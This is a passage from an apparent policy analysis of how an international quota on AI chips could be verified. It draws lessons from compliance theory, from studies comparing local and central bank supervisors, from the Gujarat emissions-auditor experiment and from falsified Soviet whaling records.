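| Both inspectorates are honest and independent | 80% |
| National inspectorate is complicit, international one measures for itself | 50% |
| National inspectorate is complicit, international one checks only false records | 0% |

The 80% figure applies when a firm is deceiving its own government. It should not be used for r in the state's condition, because a state that tolerates the surplus will also keep its inspectors quiet. Suppose exposure would cost the state only $1 billion and the surplus would gain it $560 million. Deterring the state would then require a 56% chance of exposure. Negotiators who counted both inspectorates would think 80% was more than enough, but the state would know the real chance was 50% and would let the surplus through.

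Partial access can still be useful. Suppose the international inspectors take their own measurements in some cases, with a 50% chance of success, and rely on the state's records in the rest. In the original example, where exposure costs $4 billion, they would need to take their own measurements in 28% of cases to reach the 14% threshold. With a strategic value of $5,000 a chip, the share would rise to 53%.

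A third source can help if it is independent of the host state. If a foreign memory supplier's delivery records had a 30% chance of revealing the surplus, adding them to the international inspectorate's 50% would raise the chance of detection to 65%. But the chances of two honest inspectorates that read the same faulty wafer counter could not be combined in this way, because both would make the same mistake.

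If each annual inspection has an independent 14% chance of finding the surplus, the chance that at least one finds it over five years is about 53%. But if the same false records fool the inspectors every time, later inspections will find no more than the first did.

### Do states break agreements by choice?

The state's condition assumes that states decide whether to comply by weighing gains against losses. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that this is usually a poor description. They think governments generally tend to keep their agreements because they negotiated terms that suited them, because officials follow established rules by habit, and because people feel obliged to obey the law. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this statistically and adopt it as a working assumption.

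In their view, most apparent violations have other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may be unable to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than the critics allow. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. An expert group found that most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. Even rich states can fail in this way. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite export controls in both countries.

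Chayes and Chayes would therefore respond to most violations with clearer rules, technical help and negotiation. They also think a treaty can survive some cheating, much as a speed limit can work when most drivers go slightly over it.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that the good record of compliance may be misleading. A school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. In the same way, states may comply with most treaties because they sign treaties that ask little of them. Downs and colleagues argue that the depth of cooperation matters, by which they mean how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

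A model of tariffs shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each threatens to suspend the agreement for a time if the other cheats. The threat works only if the cheater would lose at least as much from the suspension as it gained by cheating. A suspension of two periods is enough to support a 5% reduction. But as the reductions get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement, so even a threat to end it permanently cannot support a reduction of more than about 37%.

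Their historical cases include violations that are hard to blame on ambiguity or lack of capacity. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan announced a cruiser that turned out to be 20% larger than stated, and two American aircraft carriers each exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, so r in the state's condition was low. Domestic politics held back its response to the violations it knew about or suspected, so D was low even when r was not.

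Fishing is a closer parallel to a host state and its chipmaker. Downs and colleagues report that compliance was poor under 11 international fisheries commissions, although the developed states responsible for many of the violations could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Governments saw little point in making their own fishermen obey limits that other countries' fishermen were likely to ignore.

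The contrast between two rules for oil tankers suggests that enforcement and good rule design work best together. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the limit. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could see. If a ship lacked the right certificate, a foreign port could detain it without help from the ship's home government, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

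A strict chip quota would be a deep agreement. It would stop host states from expanding a very profitable industry while demand was growing fast, so good average compliance with easier treaties is weak evidence of how they would behave. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States also have a weaker claim to lack the capacity to comply than developing countries did when reporting on chemicals, although checking a running fab does need methods that do not yet exist. The argument of Downs and colleagues therefore seems to fit a chip quota better.

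Ambiguity would still matter, because parties could disagree about how to rate a new chip or when to count it. Clearer definitions would leave a complicit state with fewer excuses and make other governments more willing to punish it.

Negotiators may also choose a weak penalty on purpose. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders in trade talks want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that the leaders themselves can cheat when domestic pressure is strong. If so, the governments with the most to gain from a surplus would try to keep D small from the start.

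### Divisions within a government

The state's condition assumes that a government has a single set of interests, but in practice different ministries would receive the benefits and bear the costs. An industry ministry might count the chipmaker's whole $2 billion profit as a national gain, in which case the chance of exposure would have to reach 50%. It might also leave the diplomatic damage, D, to the foreign ministry, which would receive none of the profit.

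Chayes and Chayes describe American arms control policy as a long negotiation between departments, and expect similar disputes over how to apply a treaty once it is in force. Officials who helped draft the rules may be embarrassed to see their government break them. Those who dislike the treaty usually argue for a convenient reading of the text rather than openly calling for a violation. An industry ministry, for example, might insist that chip dies awaiting packaging on December 31 did not count toward the year's quota. Complicity could begin with a series of such readings, even if no one had decided to cheat.

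An international inspectorate's evidence and publicity might strengthen the officials and legislators who want to comply. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) discusses a working paper by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, who points out that publicity also alerts the companies that would lose from compliance. Those companies will fight back, and the two sides' efforts may partly cancel out. A critical report on a Taiwanese fab could lead legislators to demand an investigation, but it could also lead TSMC's suppliers and shareholders to demand that the government defend the company.

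Much would therefore depend on which ministry controlled the national inspectorate. Inspectors who answered to the industry ministry might ignore a surplus that they would have reported under the foreign ministry, even if the country's total gains and risks were the same.

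## Statistical comparisons of local and central regulators

The theory shows when a government would gain from lenient inspectors, but not how lenient real inspectors are. To measure that, researchers look for cases in which the rules stay the same and the regulator changes. If two agencies examine the same firm under the same law and one is consistently more lenient, the difference probably comes from the agency. The best cases come from banking, because many banks have had both a local and a central supervisor.

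### State and federal examiners at American banks

An American bank can get its licence from the federal government or from a state. A state-licensed bank answers to both the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 1994 Congress passed the Riegle Act to reduce the burden of double examinations. Under the system that followed, the two supervisors take turns examining most of these banks, alternating every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

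*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the grades that federal and state examiners gave banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners grade each bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern), both overall and on six components, including capital, management and loan quality. Because the calendar determined which agency examined a bank next, a bank could not choose the more lenient agency in a bad year, and federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

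Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap appeared in all six components but was widest for management, where examiners rely most on their own judgement. Counting wafers would leave an inspector less room for judgement than grading management does, but someone would still have to decide whether a batch of dies was really scrap.

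The banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns during federal turns. Some of these figures began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If banks were preparing for the stricter examiner, the true gap between the agencies is larger than the gap in their grades.

A milder grade may be correct, so Agarwal and colleagues checked what happened to the banks later. A bank was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress if the gap between its past federal and state grades was one standard deviation larger. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these correlations do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

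The rotation seems to have weakened supervision. Before it began, federal and state examiners both examined each bank in every cycle. Once they alternated, the state-licensed banks received better grades than similar nationally licensed banks and held slightly less capital. Supervision could weaken in a similar way under a treaty that, to save money, sent international inspectors to a fab every second year and accepted the national inspectorate's report in between.

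### Why the state examiners were milder

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for state examiners' leniency, and the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. They were more lenient when banks most needed supervision, because strict supervision would then have hurt local jobs and lending most. A national inspectorate might likewise be strict with a chipmaker in a boom but more lenient when orders fell and enforcing a quota could close a production line.

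States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, also gave grades closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

The study found no evidence that corruption explained the gap. States with more convictions of corrupt officials did not have more lenient examiners. The "revolving door", in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them, did not explain the gap either, since examiners in the most lenient states moved into finance jobs least often. This last test is weaker than it looks, because the study also uses such moves as a sign of an examiner's skill. A high rate of moves could reflect both skilled examiners and tempting job offers, and the two effects might partly cancel out.

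### The state supervisors' objections

In a March 2012 letter, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), the state officials' professional association, objected to a January draft of the study on the grounds that a grade can rarely be credited to one agency. State and federal examiners share their findings, and in a joint examination they settle the grade together, whichever agency leads. In response, the 2013 version reports that the results do not change when it leaves out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, the ones that have joint examinations. Informal cooperation at the remaining banks would tend to bring the two agencies' grades closer together, so it cannot easily explain why they differ.

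The draft also said that grades do not change between examinations. CSBS called this incorrect, since regulators often downgraded banks during the financial crisis based on quarterly reports alone. The later version says in one place that changes between examinations are rare, but still says in another that grades can change only at an examination.

The FDIC shared the supervision of 86% of the banks in one of the draft's main tables. According to another objection in the letter, the draft's own results showed that the FDIC was more likely than the states both to downgrade and to upgrade banks, which would mean it changed ratings more often rather than being stricter. In the 2013 figures, however, the FDIC made 60% of the downgrades at these banks but only 46% of the upgrades.

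CSBS argued more convincingly that a harsher grade is not necessarily the right one. State examiners may know that a local downturn is temporary, or that a bank's managers have handled one before. The evidence on later distress partly answers this argument, but Agarwal and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the states' milder approach was bad on balance, because an economy in which no bank ever got into trouble would probably have too little risk-taking.

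The state supervisors were most offended by the draft's suggestion that they were "captured by the constituents they supervise", and said the draft had no evidence for this. The later version largely vindicated them, since it tested for corruption and found none.

The state supervisors also pointed out that the study's opening example, which the 2013 version keeps, was Washington Mutual, a failed bank that had answered only to a federal regulator for most of its life. Federal agencies had supervised the largest banks before the crisis, and according to the letter they never classed any of the largest bailed-out banks as a problem. The state supervisors had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point matters for chips because federal examiners were much less independent of a bank whose collapse would have endangered the whole country's economy than of a small bank in Georgia. TSMC's importance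 to Taiwan is closer to that of the large bank.

### Large German banks under the European Central Bank

In November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of roughly 130 euro-area banks from national authorities, including most of those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities kept supervising smaller banks, and the same rules still applied to both groups.

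*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) covers 43 German banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The ECB took over supervision of 29, and German supervisors kept the other 14. A bank's model gives each loan a risk weight. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50 million of risky assets, and the bank must hold capital in proportion. Banks therefore prefer low weights, but supervisors must approve the models and can demand higher weights.

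Many German companies borrow from several banks, which makes it possible to compare how different banks rated the same borrower at the same time. After the ECB took over supervision of some of these banks, their risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those at the other banks. Loan losses did not change, which suggests that risk weights rose because supervision became stricter, not because lending became riskier.

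The increase roughly offset the lenient treatment that larger banks had received under German supervision. These banks had reported weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrowers, even though their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. The difference in weights disappeared after the takeover.

The size of the effect depended on who sat on the supervisory team. The ECB's teams include officials from the national authorities, but the head of a team cannot come from the bank's home country. At first the ECB was short of staff, and German officials filled most places on the teams for its smaller banks. When Haselmann and colleagues left these banks out, the increase in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1. Among ECB-supervised banks of similar size, those with subsidiaries in other euro countries had slightly fewer German officials on their teams, and their risk weights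 rose by 2.2 points more. An international inspectorate that borrowed most of its staff from the host state might therefore be little stricter than the national one.

The main weakness is that the ECB took over supervision of the big banks, so a change that affected only big banks could look like an effect of ECB supervision. Haselmann and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing banks above and below €15 billion in assets among those that stayed under German supervision, and found none. The main result also held when they included only banks with less than €50 billion in assets. However, the comparison group has only 14 banks, all from one country.

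Haselmann and colleagues disagree with the American study about motives. They found that German supervisors favoured large banks but not troubled ones, and infer that the supervisors were acting out of self-interest. A large bank can offer better jobs and lobby harder, whereas officials protecting the local economy would have been gentlest with banks close to failure. That inference is shaky because a government may also protect a large bank as a national champion, in which case the supervisors were doing what their government wanted. The economic models show that the two explanations call for different remedies, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

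### What the stricter supervisor did not know

The ECB's strictness came with some loss of knowledge about which borrowers were likely to default. Haselmann and colleagues scored how well the banks' models distinguished borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, with 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed with German supervisors, but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks under the ECB.

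The ECB banks' models missed out on an improvement that the smaller banks made, but the loss was small and the ECB banks' models remained better. Their estimates also became more alike, especially for safe borrowers. The ECB appears to have pushed for caution in general because it was less able to tell borrowers apart. A foreign inspector who did not understand a fab's yields could make a similar mistake by assuming the same scrap rate everywhere, which would penalise a fab with real production problems and make cheating easier at one with unusually good yields.

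Some of the risk also moved to banks that the ECB did not directly supervise. Banks under ECB supervision cut their lending to a given company by about 10% relative to nationally supervised banks, and made deeper cuts for risky borrowers. Nearly all the risky corporate bonds held by German banks ended up with the smaller, nationally supervised ones. Advanced wafer production could not move so easily, because few plants can do it. Packaging could, since smaller firms already take the orders that TSMC cannot fill. If international inspectors visited only the largest packaging plants, those smaller firms would be the natural place to package chips made above the quota.

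Before taking over supervision, the ECB checked the banks' books itself. The review took more than 6,000 people a year and cost nearly €500 million for outside auditors and consultants alone. It concluded that banks had understated the amount they needed to set aside for bad loans by 20.5% on average. Only 8% of the total correction involved breaches of accounting rules. The rest came from banks using their discretion in ways that national supervisors had accepted but the ECB disliked.

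Bischof, Elfers and Rudolf (2023), in *Can supervisors enforce transparent accounting when the rules leave room for management*, followed banks from 2011 to 2017. They found that, on the whole, the more the ECB had corrected a bank's figures, the more the bank later set aside for bad loans, although the ECB could not formally order it to do so. The effect was weaker in countries whose own supervisor was capable and took an active part in accounting questions. Bischof and colleagues think such supervisors had probably been lenient on purpose. The ECB also depended on their staff, which gave the national supervisors bargaining power.

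This finding is awkward for a chip quota because the states with the most important fabs probably also have the most capable engineers. Taiwan could give an international inspectorate excellent help, but the inspectorate would find it hard to overrule the people providing it. However, the evidence comes from fewer than 20 countries, and those with strong supervisors may differ from the rest in other ways.

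### European rules in national hands

In an earlier European case, a central body set a target and national authorities decided how to meet it. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, told 61 large banks to raise their core capital from 5% to 9% of their risk-weighted assets by the following June. It left national supervisors to approve each bank's plan and specified no enforcement measures.

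*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 of these banks with 143 others that had no target. Between 2010 and 2012, the banks with a target increased the capital that counted toward it by 16.2%, but the equity in their accounts grew by only 6.1%. At the other banks, both grew by about 16%.

Much of the difference came from deductions. Regulators normally subtract items that may be worthless in a crisis, such as goodwill, which is the amount a company pays for another firm beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The banks with a target reduced these deductions by 23%, so the same equity produced more official capital. Investors do not seem to have believed that the banks were safer. The price of insuring their debt against default did not fall relative to that of other banks, though the comparison included only 11 banks without a target.

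National governments helped banks raise their official capital. The Italian and Portuguese states underwrote special securities that counted as official capital but not as ordinary equity, and other countries changed their rules in ways that raised it. Official capital rose most relative to equity where national supervisors had more discretion and where lending seemed likely to shrink. Gropp and colleagues therefore conclude that the authorities were protecting their economies in the short term.

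The result depends heavily on Italy and Portugal. Without them, the average effect is no longer statistically significant after allowing for differences between the banks, though weak banks elsewhere in Europe still show the effect. The supervisors' leniency is also inferred mostly from the banks' figures, since what officials approved, and why, could not be observed.

A government could meet a chip quota in much the same way. If the quota were measured in H100-equivalents, a host state could rate its own chipmaker's newest design too low, report full compliance without falsifying any records, and still ship more computing power than it had agreed to. International inspectors who could count the chips but had no say in how to rate them would find nothing wrong.

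### Publicly owned plants

Some host states own part of their chipmakers, so it matters whether regulators are more lenient with publicly owned facilities. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

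The table shows how public facilities differed from private ones after adjusting for factors such as size, past violations and local poverty. The last three rows cover only facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of clean air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
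| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. The 20% increase in high-priority air violations, for example, means that about one more facility in a hundred was in serious breach. The evidence on leniency is also weaker than the evidence on violations, since only the difference in fines is statistically significant. The difference in compliance was no longer significant when the air study was extended to every type of plant, perhaps because the plants were too varied to compare.

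Konisky and Teodoro attribute the violations to politics. A private company can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but the manager of a public utility may have to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Regulators know that a fine on a public utility falls on the public, and they cannot easily shut down a town's water supply. The study does not measure these motives directly.

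A chipmaker earns large profits and can easily afford to keep records and admit inspectors, so it cannot blame poor compliance on a lack of money, as a town waterworks might. But most of the public plants and utilities in the study belong to local governments and answer to state or federal regulators. The same national government could both own and regulate a fab, and it would have more reason to be lenient than a federal agency has with a town.

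Teodoro and Konisky (2015) give a shorter account of the work in *Environmental Regulation* and suggest remedies that include subsidies for compliance, different incentives for regulators and privatisation. Privatisation would help less in enforcing a chip quota, because a government that sold its shares would still tax the chipmaker's profits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives and measured the result, whereas the studies above compare existing agencies. Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements would cost, so some auditors presumably did not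 take them.

Under the existing rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reporting, but neither rule had made the reports reliable.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, at 473 factories. A randomly chosen half kept the old system. At the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate technical team repeated about a fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the team's.

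Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

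Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some separate evidence that the pay for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

For a chip quota, the more important limit is that Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate reports. It helped design the experiment and could punish the factories that the auditors exposed. A host state that preferred not to know about a surplus would be in the same position as the factories, so making its inspectorate independent of the chipmaker would not be enough if the inspectorate still depended on the government. The equivalent reform would be for the other parties to the agreement to choose and pay the inspectors and repeat some of their measurements.

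### Legal power over the local inspectors

In each case where outsiders made supervision stricter, they had legal authority. If American state and federal examiners cannot agree on a grade, each agency can issue its own. The ECB supervises large banks under European law and can take over supervision of a smaller one that threatens financial stability. Gujarat's regulator can close a factory and have its water and electricity cut off. The EBA had much less control over how banks met its target in 2011, and many of them met it largely on paper.

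The Coalition Technical Body in the draft AI agreement would be closer to the EBA in this respect, given the American and Chinese vetoes. It would also have no authority over Taiwan's inspectors unless Taiwan agreed. An international inspectorate would therefore probably gain less from distance alone than American and German supervision did. But inspectors from a rival power would have a stronger motive to find a violation than an ECB official has at a German bank.

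Replacing local inspectors with foreign ones could also mean losing more knowledge at a fab than at a bank. Federal and state examiners grade banks on the same scale, and the ECB could draw on national officials who already knew the banks. An inspector from abroad would have to learn a production process that chipmakers treat as a trade secret. But the inspector would need far less inside knowledge to count finished accelerators as they leave a packaging plant than to judge whether a fab's reported yield is plausible.

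None of these studies covers a government that itself ordered the violation. The lenient authorities were protecting jobs, lending or a favoured firm, and most of what they let pass was a matter of judgement. A host state that wanted extra accelerators for its military would have a stronger motive, and it could order its inspectors to lie.

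## What archives show about inspectors on Soviet whaling fleets

Unlike the regulators in the banking and pollution studies, inspectors on Soviet whaling ships worked for a government that had ordered the violations. From 1948, Soviet fleets killed far more whales than the government reported under an international agreement it had signed, usually with a government inspector on board. The fleets kept secret records of their real catches, and enough survive for researchers to compare what the inspectors saw with what Moscow told other governments.

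### Each whaling state inspected itself

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set a yearly limit on the total Antarctic catch. It also set closed seasons, closed areas and minimum lengths, and banned the killing of calves, nursing mothers and some species. Ivashchenko and Clapham explain in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that the Antarctic limit was set in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, which supposedly yielded about the same amount of oil. Within the limit, a fleet could catch whichever of these species it liked, however scarce, unless a separate rule protected them.

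The convention did not let the Commission divide the limit among countries, so the five main whaling states negotiated shares among themselves. The Soviet share in 1962 was 20%.

Each state put its own inspector on its factory ships, where crews cut up the whales that smaller catcher boats had killed. Each state also punished its own whalers and sent its own figures to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. A government that saw another country's fleet breaking the rules had no formal way to report the violations to the Commission.

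### Inspectors with production bonuses

The Soviet state owned the whaling fleets and set each one's production target, mainly by the total weight of whales caught. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes the system, drawing on interviews with former whalers and biologists and on formerly secret reports. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting a target and 60% for exceeding it by 20%. Fleets that met their target were often given a higher one. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet caught about 142,000 tons in the 1961–62 season against a target of 128,500, and its next target was about 138,000.

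The ministry that ran the fleets also appointed and paid the inspectors. They received every type of production bonus, including some that the scientists on board did not get. A strict inspector would have reduced his own pay and that of the crew he had to live with for seven or eight months.

The inspectors' official duties were contradictory too. In their 1967 report, the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* described their main task as helping the fleet meet its targets while reducing the number of violations. That September, the fleet was behind its plan when it found right whales, a protected species, off Sakhalin Island. It killed 126 of them and beat its monthly weight target by 69%. The inspectors wrote that the fleet could not have met its annual target without breaking the rules. The fleet killed 132 right whales that season, and only one led to a fine.

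Fines were small. An inspector's report on the *Vladivostok* fleet in 1968 recorded 869 illegally killed whales. The ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people, averaging 73 roubles each, or about 2% of a typical whaler's basic annual pay.

Some inspectors did try to enforce the rules. The one on the *Vladivostok* cabled Moscow when the fleet began hunting bowheads, another protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain kept hunting for two weeks, until the ministry told him to stop.

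The *Dalniy Vostok* inspectors went further in 1968, imposing strict penalties early in the season, and the fleet reached only 58% of its monthly target. The ministry then instructed the inspectors and the fleet's managers to work together to fulfil the plan. At another point, two telegrams arrived from Moscow together. In one, a deputy minister called the illegal catches unacceptable. The other was a request for an extra 12,000 tons. The inspectors gave the crews their strictest warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. But it was soon killing undersized whales again, because it could not meet its target without them.

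Ivashchenko and Clapham do not know why some officials occasionally objected to the violations. These inspectors knew how to find illegally caught whales, and their penalties worked as long as the ministry supported them, so more staff or better training would have made little difference.

### True figures at home, false figures abroad

Crews and scientists filled in a "whale passport" for each whale, recording its species, sex, length and where it was killed. They had little reason to lie, because the state kept these records secret. The inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the data, often daily or weekly. They deleted protected species from the records or relabeled them as legal ones, and removed calves, nursing mothers and most undersized whales. They left in a few violations to make the figures look realistic. The ministry probably combined the figures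 from all the fleets before sending them abroad, to keep the total within the Soviet quota.

The same inspectors could insist on accuracy when a fleet was misleading its own ministry. Before they boarded the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1967, its managers had been recording groups of undersized whales as a smaller number of legal-sized ones. The inspectors objected, and the practice stopped. That year's secret production report still listed only 4,785 whales, none of them blue, right or gray. The inspectors' and scientists' reports listed 5,097, including 43 blue, 132 right and 124 gray whales.

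The Soviet government had a fairly competent inspectorate that gave it useful information, but the same inspectors helped prepare the false figures that other governments received. A foreign expert who tested the inspectors' skills would have learned nothing about whether to trust those figures.

### Recovering the real catch

In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to the Russian president, revealed the illegal whaling at a conference in Texas. According to the editors' foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008), a memoir by a Soviet whale biologist, several of Berzin's colleagues then came forward to help correct the record. Some had taken personal risks to save the real data. The rules required scientists to destroy whale passports within a few months, but Dmitri Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 from one fleet, covering 15 years.

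The North Pacific figures come mostly from reports that researchers later found in Russian public archives. In *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found that reports on the same fleet sometimes disagreed. After talking to people who had been there, they chose the scientists' and inspectors' figures over those in the production reports.

The table shows the totals for each ocean and for six of the main groups of whales.

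| Whales | Antarctic: reported | Antarctic: killed | North Pacific: reported | North Pacific: killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 153,686 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| All species | 185,778 | at least 338,336 | 169,638 | at least 190,183 |

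In the Antarctic, Soviet fleets killed 18 humpbacks for every one they reported. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* (Walsh, 1999) reports that Soviet fleets took more humpbacks there from 1949 to 1972 than all other countries' fleets combined.

The North Pacific totals make the reports look more accurate than they were. The Soviet Union falsified its figures for 8 of the 12 species it hunted there, and it often misreported the sex and length of the whales it did count. Some records are missing, and adding an estimate for the missing sperm whales would raise the North Pacific total to 195,783.

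The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed in both oceans, and more sei whales in the North Pacific. Both species were usually legal to hunt, so invented catches could account for oil and meat that had come from protected whales. The historian Kurk Dorsey has suggested another motive, which was to use up the season's total limit sooner so that other countries' fleets would go home and the Soviet fleets could hunt without competition. Ivashchenko and Clapham doubt this because a quick check suggests that the over-reporting was too small to end a season early.

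False reports also led the Commission to make a bad rule. Soviet fleets were killing large numbers of small female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reporting many of them as males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt females, which were already severely depleted.

### Suspicion without accusation

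Other governments had good reasons to be suspicious. From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to limit its Antarctic catch to 3,000 units a season, but in those years it increased its fleets there from two to four, even though two could easily have caught the whole amount. Soviet whalers also returned identification tags that scientists had fired into two humpbacks, but reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three experts whom the Commission asked to assess Antarctic stocks found the Soviet data so strange that they ignored most of it.

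Norwegian whalers discussed the matter among themselves in 1960, but nobody raised it formally at the Commission for fear that the Soviet Union would leave and make any agreement impossible. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union had been partly exposed, but it faced almost no consequences. A chip agreement could have the same weakness if its members depended on one large producer and were afraid of losing it.

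### Seventeen years of delay

Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s. The International Observer Scheme did not begin until 1972.

The Soviet Union had the most to lose from international observers. According to a secret report from 1961, 60% of its Antarctic catch broke the rules, and observers would put an end to all of that illegal catch. At the Commission, Soviet delegates supported having observers in principle but kept finding reasons to wait. They first refused to discuss it while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. Then they wanted all five whaling states to ratify their agreement on shares, and later they wanted to renegotiate the shares. The fisheries minister also demanded that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries.

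Other states contributed to the delay. Norway and the Netherlands had left the convention during a dispute over shares. Japan often supported the Soviet position, but in 1964 it refused to renegotiate shares until the other states had accepted the rules for observers. The Soviet Union insisted on renegotiating shares first. The first version of the scheme expired in 1966 without being used. In the 1964–65 season alone, while these talks continued, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales, all protected by then.

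### Sperm whale lengths before and after 1972

The observer scheme created a natural before-and-after test. If whalers had been lying about the size of their catch, the figures they reported should have changed once foreigners were on board to check.

*Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) applied this test to Japan, which also hunted sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere, by comparing the lengths Japan reported with those in the secret Soviet records that Tormosov saved. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham 2015) had already made the same comparison for the North Pacific. Few female sperm whales reach 11.6 metres, the minimum legal length before 1972. The table shows the share of females at or above that length.

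| Fleets | Before observers | With observers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Southern Hemisphere | 98.1% | 9.1% |
| Soviet, Southern Hemisphere | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Japanese, North Pacific | 97.3% | 11.7% |
| Soviet, North Pacific | 6.6% | 2.7% |

(The southern figures cover 1960–71 and the years from 1972, and the northern ones cover 1968–69 and 1973–74.)

Before 1972, 88.5% of the females that Japan reported in the south were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. No natural population has nearly all its adults within 40 centimetres of each other, just above the legal limit. Japan and the Soviet Union hunted in similar areas, and Soviet crews had a strong incentive to look for large whales because their targets were set by weight. In August 1969, two Japanese fleets reported that 454 of the 461 females they caught in one part of the North Pacific were of legal size. A Soviet fleet working there that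 month recorded only 8 females of legal size out of 250.

This is strong evidence that Japan's earlier figures were false, but weaker evidence that the observers made later ones accurate. The Commission lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in the same year that the observers arrived, which removed much of the reason to falsify lengths. A Japanese whaler who caught a 10-metre female in 1973 could report her real length without breaking any rule. If whalers had started exaggerating the lengths of whales below the new minimum, the figures should bunch just above 9.2 metres, but Clapham and Ivashchenko report a natural-looking spread. This suggests that false measurements became much less common.

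### What ended the large illegal catches

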